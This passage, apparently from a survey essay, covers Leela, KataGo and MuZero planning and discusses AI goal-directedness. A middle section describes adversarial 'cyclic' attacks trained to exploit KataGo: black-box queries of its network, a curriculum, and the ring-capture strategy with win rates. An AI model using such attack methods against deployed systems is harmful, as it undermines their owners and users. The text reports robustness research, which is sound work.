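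To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed before and fail 129 it had solved. The experiment shows that the network had the information to solve most of the forgotten puzzles and that some kind of preference kept it from doing so. It doesn't show how the network implements its caution. The measure of threats came from an old version of Stockfish, so it may match Leela's own concepts only roughly.

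The preference is usually good. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the complete network scored about 600 rating points higher than the version cut off one layer earlier, even though most of the forgetting happens in that last layer. Sacrifices are rarely sound in ordinary games, unlike in puzzle collections.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the training method caused these errors. They ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. The network would therefore have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in training. They most likely never did, and the network applied a rule that suits the positions it had seen. In a real game, Leela's search recovers the solution given enough time, although the network's bad first guess slows this down.

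### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go programs have a worse gap of this kind, and search hasn't fixed it. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games.

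Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker used AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, it first played early versions from KataGo's training and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

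The first attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker against the protected program, using about 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo.

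The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then captures the whole ring by surrounding it from outside. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker used 600 simulations for each of its own moves, and KataGo used up to ten million.

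| KataGo's simulations per move | Early-passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but very slowly, probably because the network keeps making the same error. Averaging can't cancel a repeated error, so the search doesn't detect the danger until it can reach the capture itself.

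The attacker plays Go badly. It loses to human amateurs who play normally and would have no chance against KataGo. But its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds in the deciding game, while Shin had five hours.

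Other self-play programs have the same weakness. People have beaten several of them with the cyclic strategy, and Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against the Go program Leela Zero, although it had trained only against KataGo. Outsiders have had less access to AlphaZero itself, but Wang and colleagues mention a separate project in which Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 65 per cent of its games against a private copy of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move. It is not known whether chess programs have weaknesses this serious, and Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

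### What the defences fixed

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which soon won none of 50 games against a newer network using just 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

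Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would work. KataGo's May 2024 network had received more than twice as much of Wu's extra training. A newly trained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move, by making it build a larger, more oblong ring. They also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and the resulting exchange brings a dead group of the attacker's back to life. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but did worse against deeper search.

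Next they alternated, over nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 simulations. An attacker from outside these rounds won 81 per cent at 512 simulations and only 4 per cent at 4,096. The training had made new attacks harder to find, at least against deep search, but KataGo was still vulnerable.

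Wu had suggested that the type of network might be responsible. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and it may have learned a local method of judging a group's safety that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it has enough time to search. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a cyclic attacker at 65,536 simulations.

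With these defences, KataGo could handle any particular attack once it had trained on it. But it didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, which a person can explain to a novice. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only itself may develop a way of judging groups that its games don't test. They propose training against a more varied population of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to generate attacks so that the program can train on many more.

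Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later combined the two types of network by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. They report that this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games. It also raised accuracy at reading ladders, long zigzag chases across the board that human players find fairly easy, from 59 to 80 per cent. These results suggest that the type of network matters after all, but they don't settle the question about self-play, because these networks learned from a million human games. Recorded games are also an easier test than an attacker trained to beat the new design, and the earlier defences did well until they faced attackers trained to beat them.

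### Does KataGo still have the goal of winning?

Dung's minimal form of goal-directedness requires a system to keep moving toward its goal despite disturbances. KataGo seems to meet this requirement in most games, since it nearly always wins against opponents who try to disrupt its play throughout. But it fails to correct for the cyclic attack. It keeps playing elsewhere while the attacker closes in on its ring of stones, although a few well-placed moves would save the ring.

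Someone could argue from this that KataGo never had the goal of winning, but a narrower one, something like reaching positions that its own value network rates highly. The two goals coincide in ordinary games, where the value network is accurate, but in the cyclic games the network misjudges positions and KataGo's moves still follow its ratings.

One reply is that losing to a rare strategy doesn't show that a program lacks a goal. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is still trying to raise its young, and someone who loses their savings to a fraud still wanted to keep them. Both are mistaken about the facts. KataGo's mistake looks similar, because it rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent when it is about to lose. Dung also requires success only in many situations, and no real agent could succeed in all of them.

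I think this reply is right about the minimal form, but it can be taken too far. If we can blame every failure on a mistaken estimate, no behaviour could ever count against a goal, and the test is empty. Dung's requirement that the goal help to predict behaviour avoids this problem. Against almost every opponent, an observer can predict far more by assuming that KataGo will find a way to win than by studying the value network's millions of parameters. In a cyclic game, that assumption predicts poorly. The attacks therefore show that KataGo's pursuit of winning is less robust than its record against strong players suggested, and they provide a way to measure the difference.

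The warbler comparison also obscures a difference that matters for the agency profile. A person who lost two games to the same trick would start to watch for it. KataGo's network doesn't change after training ends, so the attacker can beat it the same way repeatedly. It became resistant only after Wu added the right positions to its training. Its failure to recover from a repeated defeat may therefore be better evidence of its level of autonomy, which for Dung includes learning, than of whether it has a goal.

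## How MuZero plans without being given the rules

MuZero runs almost the same search as AlphaZero, but without the rules AlphaZero uses to determine which position follows from a move. It uses a learned model instead, which it trains to predict rewards, values and good moves after a sequence of imagined moves.

### Three learned functions

The learned model consists of three functions. The representation function, h, converts what the program has observed into a block of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state, along with a predicted reward. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. Schrittwieser and colleagues define them as

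s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ),

where the o's are the observations up to the present, k counts the imagined moves, and aₖ is the latest of them.

In chess, h receives the last 100 board positions and produces 256 eight-by-eight grids, or 16,384 numbers. In Atari games, it receives the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them, and reduces these 1.2 million numbers to 9,216. The actions are included because an action doesn't always change the picture.

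In the position with the queen sacrifice on e8, h converts the recent positions into s₀, and f gives the first move probabilities and value. Suppose the search selects the sacrifice. AlphaZero would use the rules to work out the new board. MuZero instead passes s₀ and a code for the move (from e2 to e8) to g, which returns s₁. MuZero never constructs a board with the queen on e8, and s₁ need not record where the queen is. From s₁, f computes probabilities for Black's reply, and a well-trained f assigns nearly all of the probability to the rook's capture of the queen. Applying g to that capture and then to White's recapture produces s₃, which f should value as an almost certain win for White. AlphaZero can use the rules to establish that this position is checkmate, whereas MuZero has only f's estimate.

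MuZero searches the way AlphaZero does, with two changes for games that award points during play. It adds the predicted rewards to the value estimate during backup, and it rescales values using the highest and lowest found in the tree, because Atari scores have no fixed range.

### Training over five imagined moves

Training adjusts all three functions together. It takes a position from a recorded game, computes s₀ from it, and then gives g the next five moves that were really played. At each step it compares the predictions with the record:

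l = Σ [L_reward(uₖ, rₖ) + L_value(zₖ, vₖ) + L_policy(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K = 5, but the reward term starts at k = 1 because no move precedes s₀. uₖ is the reward the program actually received, and πₖ is the share of the search's visits that went to each move at that point in the game. In board games, zₖ is the final result, and the designers drop the reward term because there are no rewards before the end. In Atari games, zₖ is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The last term penalises large parameters, as in AlphaZero.

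Only h receives the recorded position, and it receives no later ones. For the model to predict the value five moves ahead, s₀ must contain the information that will matter by then, and g must carry it forward. But the loss has no term that compares s₁ with the real next position, so any hidden state is acceptable if it leads to the right rewards, values and move probabilities.

### What replaces the rules, and what remains

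AlphaZero's search uses the rules for three jobs, and MuZero handles each of them differently.

| Job | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what follows a move | Rules give the next position | g predicts the next hidden state |
| Excluding illegal moves | Rules exclude them throughout the tree | Rules exclude them at the root only; elsewhere f learns to give them low probability |
| Recognising the end of the game | Rules stop the search and supply the result | The search can continue, using f's value estimates |

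MuZero does not need a list of legal moves inside the search tree because illegal moves never occur in its training games, so the prediction function f soon learns not to predict them. To handle positions after the end of a game, MuZero is trained as if a finished game stayed finished, with the same result at every later step.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects search in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They trained MuZero with an added decoder network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. One search tree included a stone placed on an occupied point and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards were blurry in both cases, but the value still favoured Black after White's late row. Over 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about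 ten moves past the end of the game. MuZero's search can therefore include impossible moves without much harm to its choice of move.

MuZero is still given the full list of actions (in Atari, 18 combinations of joystick and button), the legal moves in the current position, and the reward. Its training data mark where each game begins and ends. During self-play, an ordinary game program applies the rules to every move MuZero actually makes.

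MuZero's search works without the rules, but its designers also used their knowledge of the rules to choose its inputs. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave h 100 past positions in chess, compared with eight in Go and shogi, so that the model could predict draws correctly. A hundred positions cover fifty moves by each player, the number specified by chess's fifty-move rule.

### Value equivalence

A model is value equivalent to the real environment if planning with either gives the same answers about reward. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formal version, which comes from earlier work by Grimm and colleagues. It starts from a set of policies and a set of value functions. For one step, the model qualifies if

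E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_real[r + γv(s′)]

for every policy and every value function v in those sets, where s′ is the next state. The equation requires only that the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows should match. The model can leave out the colour of the background, and anything else that has no bearing on reward.

The model can even predict states that never occur. Suppose a ghost in a maze turns left or right with equal probability, and the value for the program is 1 if it turns left and 0 if it turns right. A model that predicts a single next state worth 0.5 gets the expected value right, although no such state ever occurs. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a model with no randomness can always match the expected value one step ahead. This supports MuZero's original design,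 in which g always gives the same output for the same input.

Voelcker and colleagues also show that MuZero's loss can be lower for such a model than for the true one. In the ghost example, a model that turns left or right at random, as the ghost does, will differ from the real ghost half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. The model with the single made-up state is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. This doesn't affect the original MuZero, but it does affect later versions designed to represent chance. They correct the model's training by subtracting an estimate of the extra variance, and find that models with randomness can still improve performance in some environments.

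How much of the real environment a value-equivalent model must contain depends on which policies and value functions it has to be right about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as these sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. A model that only has to be right about sensible play can be much simpler than one that has to be right about every possible way of playing.

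Researchers often call MuZero's learned model a world model, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes it with those built for planning, which don't have to reproduce observations. The term suggests broader knowledge than MuZero is trained to learn. A person who knows chess can say where the pieces would be after a move, and could use the same knowledge to play a variant in which the aim is to lose. MuZero's training doesn't require its model to keep information that would matter only under a different aim.

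Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded at those tasks 97.6 per cent of the time, but at new tasks with new reward functions only 26.5 per cent of the time. The narrow model may be one reason. The researchers also point out that MuZero could not know the new rewards until it came across them, which would have been a problem even with a perfect model.

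They found a clearer weakness when they decoded hidden states from Chaser, a maze game. The current hidden state recorded the character's position precisely, but the position was lost after five imagined steps. A character's position in a maze affects its future reward, so losing it is a failure to learn. Value equivalence describes what a perfectly trained model could leave out, but a real model may also leave out information it needs.

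### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs using 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero's network used only 16 blocks of layers for each position in the search tree, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each pass through g may add to the analysis already stored in the hidden state, so that the analysis of a position improves as the program searches further.

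MuZero played 57 Atari games, scored on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human tester's performance. Its median score was 2,041 per cent and its mean was 4,999 per cent. R2D2, the best earlier program, had a median of 1,921 per cent and a mean of 4,025 per cent without using a model or search. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. MuZero used 20 billion frames of each game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version called MuZero Reanalyze, which repeats the search on old games with the newest network to get better training targets, reached a median of 731 per cent with a hundredth as many frames.

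MuZero scored zero in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where the human tester scored 4,753 and 6,464. Both games require a long stretch of correct play before the player earns any points. A model that learns only what is relevant to reward has very little to learn from until it receives some reward, and a search of 50 simulations won't find a reward that is hundreds of steps away.

### How much the search contributes

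Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how long the trained programs searched. In Go, MuZero kept improving as search time rose to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training, and it improved as much as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, levelled off, and fell a little with much longer searches. MuZero also played the Atari games well with a single simulation, following the policy network without search.

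Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained a similar network by Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from experience without searching. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned to play effectively even when limited to six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight actions, but more simulations led to much better play.

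In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects by switching each of three uses of search on and off: supplying the training targets, choosing moves in training games, and choosing moves in the final test. They used eight tasks, which were three Atari-style games, including Pac-Man, three simulated bodies to control, Go on a nine-by-nine board, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. They scored each version on a scale where 0 was an untrained network and 100 was the full program.

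| Where the program searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, apart from one step of look-ahead for the targets | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Training moves | 66.7 |
| Training targets and training moves | 90.3 |
| Training targets, training moves and the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes from better training. Search during the final test added less than ten points to the median, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

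They also limited how deep the search could go during training, then tested the resulting policy network on its own. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, where deeper search helped, two steps were enough for reasonable results. In Go, however, the full program won only 72 per cent of its games against a strong amateur-level program. Two-step search may be enough to reach that level but far from enough to produce a network like AlphaZero's.

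Some of MuZero's advantage may come from learning a model rather than searching with it. Anand and colleagues compared programs on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games that can generate new levels. Q-learning scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same program scored 0.45 when it also learned a five-step model like MuZero's but didn't plan with it, and the full MuZero scored 0.50. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from learning to predict, presumably because this gave the network a better representation of the game.

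### Where the learned model goes wrong

A learned model is most reliable for the kind of play it was trained on. Jinke He and colleagues measured this in Cart Pole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, in a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and in the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero for each game and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the game's actual rewards.

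The model's predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew as it predicted further ahead, even for MuZero's own usual play. They were also larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training were especially inaccurate in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when used to evaluate the better policies MuZero learned later. This limits the improvements planning can find, since a search can't identify a better policy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

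When He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all moves as equally promising at first, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it had some success, but much less than the same search with the real rules. With the guidance restored, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy network therefore saves MuZero time and also keeps the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate.

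This test was severe because the researchers had also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, although training had covered only ten. MuZero doesn't normally depend on such long predictions. But Hamrick and colleagues found a related problem with the value network in place. When they had the program search all moves evenly, its performance collapsed, even with the real rules, because the value network was unreliable in positions that the policy network would have avoided.

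Wrong value estimates can lead AlphaZero to bad moves too, as the cyclic attack on KataGo showed for a program of the same type. But a search that uses the real rules can correct an estimate once it reaches the capture or checkmate. MuZero's search has no such check. In an unfamiliar position, its predictions of what each move does and its estimates of the resulting positions may both be wrong.

Guei and colleagues investigated why MuZero plays so well despite these errors. Besides Gomoku, they studied nine-by-nine Go, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In the two board games, the decoded boards were accurate for several imagined moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoded images lost small moving objects first, including the ball in Breakout. But in Go, the errors in value partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged over many steps, as the search does. Longer searches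 kept improving play in both board games, but thousands of simulations made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

The decoded pictures probably make the hidden states look more complete than they usually are, because training with the decoder rewarded the network for keeping visual detail. The results on playing strength are more reliable, since the decoder had no consistent effect on how well the programs played.

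The accuracy of the model still influences which method researchers choose. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) deals with games that don't stop while the program is planning. Its search first works through the moves the program has already committed to, then plans from the state they will lead to. The paper uses a perfect simulator for this and says the method requires one. A learned model could also predict this state, but each plan would then start from a state that already contained errors.

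### Does learning the rules make MuZero more autonomous?

Since Dung counts learning towards autonomy, MuZero should rank higher than AlphaZero, whose designers had to supply the rules. The difference is probably small, though. Dung counts built-in knowledge against autonomy because it leaves the designer in control of the system's behaviour. But the rules of chess give AlphaZero very little guidance about how to play well, and nobody thinks a human player is less autonomous for having read them in a book.

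A better argument for MuZero is that it can plan when nobody has written down the rules, so it needs less help from its designers to get started. It still needs an environment to practise in, and for Atari it practised for the equivalent of ten years per game.

The high level of autonomy also requires goals that the designer didn't intend. Dung means goals in the minimal sense, so a learned tendency to keep the king safe might count. But AlphaZero has such tendencies too, and learning the rules adds nothing to them. If anything, MuZero's training ties its knowledge more closely to the reward its designers chose, because the reward determines what the model needs to represent. Dung's table lists game-playing reinforcement learning agents as an example of minimal autonomy, and MuZero's learned model doesn't seem to move it far beyond that.

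### How deep is the planning?

In Go, MuZero deserves its reputation for deep planning because it makes good use of searches far longer than those it trained on. But even in Go, a good policy network can compensate for a much shorter search. Danihelka and colleagues changed how MuZero selects moves and got strong Go play from training with as few as two or four simulations per move.

MuZero's search in Atari games is much shallower than its long-term results suggest. Guei and colleagues give an average depth of about 15 steps for 50 simulations in Pong. If each step lasts four frames, as in the original MuZero, that is one second of play. The value network's estimates cover a much longer period. Schrittwieser and colleagues set the discount at 0.997 per step, so a point 333 steps away, or about 22 seconds, counts for 37 per cent of its worth. Most of MuZero's ability to account for distant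 rewards in these games therefore comes from values it learned in training rather than from search during play.

Deeper search can still help. In *OptionZero*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had MuZero learn sequences of actions that it could treat as a single move. The program joins actions as long as the probability of the whole sequence stays above one half. If each action has a probability of 0.8, for example, it joins three, because 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁴ is only 0.41. The search can then reach further ahead with the same number of simulations. Across 26 Atari games, the mean score rose from 923 per cent of the human level to 1,054 per cent with sequences of up to three actions. Allowing sequences of up to six brought no further gain, with a mean score of 1,026 per cent.

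## Where the objective comes from and whose goal it is

However far AlphaZero and MuZero search, they need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and people supplied it. The rules of chess, shogi and Go determine who wins, and the designers scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Game makers wrote the scoring for the Atari games decades before MuZero existed.

### From the rules to the chosen move

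In AlphaZero, the result of a game affects moves in later games mainly by training the value network, whose predictions guide the search. The search uses a real result directly only when a simulation reaches the end of the game, and MuZero's search never uses real results directly.

A policy can affect how likely each result of the game is, but it cannot change the function that assigns each result its reward.

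Nothing else in the program changes that function either. Training updates the network's parameters, and each search records visit counts and average values for the moves in its tree, but none of these numbers is used to calculate the result. If AlphaZero comes to rate a certain sacrifice much more highly than it used to, that is because the sacrifice led to better results by a standard that did not change.

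AlphaZero's objective covers only a single game, which would be a limitation in a match. Suppose one move wins 60 per cent of the time and loses 40 per cent, for a value of 0.2, while another leads to a certain draw, with a value of 0. A player who needs only a draw to win the match would take the draw. AlphaZero would choose the first move, because it has no way to value draws more highly in the last round. Silver and colleagues could have changed this objective, just as they had changed AlphaGo Zero's to allow for draws.

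### Rewarding AlphaZero for diverse play

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, changed the objective much more in *Diversifying AI*. They were interested in chess puzzles that people can solve but strong programs find hard. They suspected that AlphaZero settles on one good way of playing, which may serve it badly in unfamiliar positions, so they trained a team of players that shared a network but played differently. All but one of the players received the reward

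r = (1 − λ)r_d + λr_e,

where r_e is the usual result, r_d is a reward for being different, and λ is a weight that the researchers set. The remaining player had λ = 1 and so played only for the result.

The diversity reward depends mostly on where a player's pieces tend to stand, compared with those of the most similar teammate. It favors positions that widen the difference. Once the difference reaches a size the researchers chose, the reward falls to zero, and beyond that it pulls the two players back together. Without this limit, the researchers expected to get players that were either good or different, but not both.

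The planning needed few changes. The network gained one more output, an estimate of future diversity rewards. The search replaced AlphaZero's value estimate with a weighted mix of that estimate and the new one, and it added up the diversity rewards along each simulated line. The players learned to castle on different sides, build different pawn structures and prefer different openings. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero on five difficult sets. When the team selected a player for each opening, it was about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero.

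The same kind of search therefore worked with an objective that no chess player has ever had. This is good evidence that the planning machinery largely doesn't depend on the particular objective it is given. People revised that objective, and none of the program's players could alter λ or the definition of diversity.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone who says that AlphaZero has a goal may mean only that attributing the goal to it helps predict its moves. They may also mean that it forms subgoals, such as winning a queen, or that it chooses its final goal. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them.

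The claim about prediction comes from Dennett (1971), whose main example in *Intentional Systems* was a chess computer. He describes three ways for an opponent to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the machine's electrical state forwards using the laws of nature. From the design stance, they would follow the instructions in its program and assume it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, they would assume the machine has certain goals and information, then work out the most rational move.

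Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. He thought an opponent's best hope was to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. His point applies even better to AlphaZero. Anyone who sees that a queen sacrifice on e8 forces mate can predict that AlphaZero will play it, without repeating its search.

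Most people can't find AlphaZero's best move in a difficult position, so this method lets them predict that it will beat them but not how. Dennett warned that such predictions fail where the design falls short of the goal, as KataGo's does in the cyclic games. He claimed only that people can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it could only play chess.

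Orseau, McGill and Legg (*Agents and Devices*, 2018) turned a version of this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by giving the output for each input, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. They tested this on an object moving around a small grid. The agent description would probably do well for AlphaZero, because one short phrase about winning helps explain its moves in an enormous number of positions.

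*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness can show how well a formal model fits a system, but can't establish objectively that the system is goal-directed. This is compatible with Dennett's account, which defines an intentional system relative to someone trying to predict it. The objection also has less force for AlphaZero than for an animal or a language model, because observers can read AlphaZero's objective in the training code instead of guessing it from behaviour, and can watch the search compute estimates of it before each move.

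AlphaZero therefore has a goal in Dennett's sense, and there is more behind the attribution than a convenient way of talking.

### Winning a queen as a subgoal

People wrote something like subgoals into older chess programs. Silver and colleagues write that the 2016 version of Stockfish scored positions by features including the pieces on the board, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero has no such list, so if it has a subgoal of winning a queen, it must have learned that subgoal.

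*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a story from Dennett in which a designer complains about a rival chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, although nothing in the program expressed that rule. Cummins suggests several ways this could happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and reject their moves as too tame, so that it turns to the queen too soon. Or good opponents might regularly threaten its knights so that only queen moves could defend them. In that case, Cummins says, the goal of bringing out the queen belongs to the opponent.

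A program might also contain a direct instruction to move the queen early. Cummins denies that even this would count as believing that the queen should come out early. A program that merely executes a rule doesn't represent it, so it can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or test it against evidence.

AlphaZero's search works forwards from the available moves, rather than setting "win the queen" as a target and looking for ways to reach it. Lines that win a queen tend to lead to positions that the value network rates highly, so an opponent can still make good predictions by assuming that AlphaZero is after the queen. The search also checks whether winning the queen is good in each position, which Cummins's program with the fixed instruction can't do. If capturing the queen would allow checkmate, the average value of the capture falls as simulations find the mate, and the search shifts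 its visits to other moves.

AlphaZero forms subgoals in the same sense that it has a goal, but its search probably doesn't store and consult them as separate items. It also readily drops them when they conflict with the final goal. For example, Go programs of this type often give up points when ahead if that makes the win safer, because winning by one point earns the same reward as winning by fifty.

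### Who chose winning

AlphaZero does not choose its final goal. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, classes it as a goal-directed system that optimises an explicit reward, and contrasts it with self-directed systems that define and refine their own objectives. Tallam is right about AlphaZero, but gives AutoGPT as an example of a self-directed system. AutoGPT chooses subgoals far more freely than AlphaZero does, but its final goal still comes from the user, who types it in for a language model to break down.

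Winning can be a goal for both AlphaZero and its researchers, but not in the same way. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning may or may not act to maximise its reward function, but the researchers are certainly trying to build one that does. AlphaZero's researchers probably didn't care much about chess results for their own sake. Silver and colleagues present the work as part of a long-standing ambition to create programs that learn for themselves from first principles. Beating Stockfish was a means to that end for them, while AlphaZero has no further purpose that winning serves.

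### Is reward what AlphaZero optimises?

AI safety researchers debate how closely a trained system's goal matches its reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that people wrongly assume reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. He says reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An AI rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up pursuing clean rooms, without trying to seize the button that delivers the reward.

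Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, such a system would take the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat the pizza and get no reward.

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods. These methods make actions that preceded high reward more likely, and the resulting policy needn't predict reward when it acts. AlphaZero, by contrast, estimates the result of each line it considers and favours the lines with high estimates, so critics of Turner's thesis name it as an exception.

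Turner agrees that a tree search optimises reward if it scores its final positions by the reward itself. He doesn't think this describes AlphaZero as a whole, because a learned network scores most of the positions, and the network plays very well without any search. His critics answer that the network only saves time, because with enough simulations the search would reach the end of every line of play and the network's errors would no longer affect its choice of move.

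The critics are right about unlimited searches, which AlphaZero never runs. The cyclic attacks on KataGo show that errors in a learned estimate can survive a great deal of search. But Turner's point about the network's strength seems to understate what search contributes. Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's policy network about 1,000 rating points below the full program, which means an expected score of about 0.3 per cent under the standard rating formula. Most of this benefit must come from searching with the learned values, since few searches in the opening or middle of a game reach the end of every important line.

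*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the share of visits each move receives in the search approximates the solution to an optimisation problem. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes that problem as maximising the estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from the policy network's original probabilities, so the search doesn't simply maximise the learned estimate either. At the solution, the selection scores of all moves are equal.

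Suppose there are only two moves. Their average values are 0.6 and 0.5 on the search's scale from 0 to 1, and the policy network gave them probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent, respectively. If the averages stayed fixed, AlphaZero's selection rule would divide the visits roughly as follows.

| Simulations | Move with value 0.6 | Move with value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 61% |
| 800 | 68% | 32% |
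| 10,000 | 87% | 13% |

After 100 simulations, AlphaZero would play the move with the lower estimated value, because the higher initial probability the network gave that move still outweighs the difference in value. A longer search gives the values more influence.

AlphaZero is therefore a limited exception to Turner's thesis. Its search explicitly optimises an estimate of reward, with a bias towards familiar moves, and uses the true reward only in lines that reach the end of the game. How close it comes to maximising the true reward depends on how accurate its estimates are in the positions it encounters.

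In chess, AlphaZero can't collect the reward for a win without winning. It therefore never faces the choice described in Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, so the definition doesn't settle whether AlphaZero is one. Ordinary games can't separate AlphaZero's learned preferences from its reward, but an experimenter could do so by reversing the score after training.

### Can AlphaZero develop broader goals by itself?

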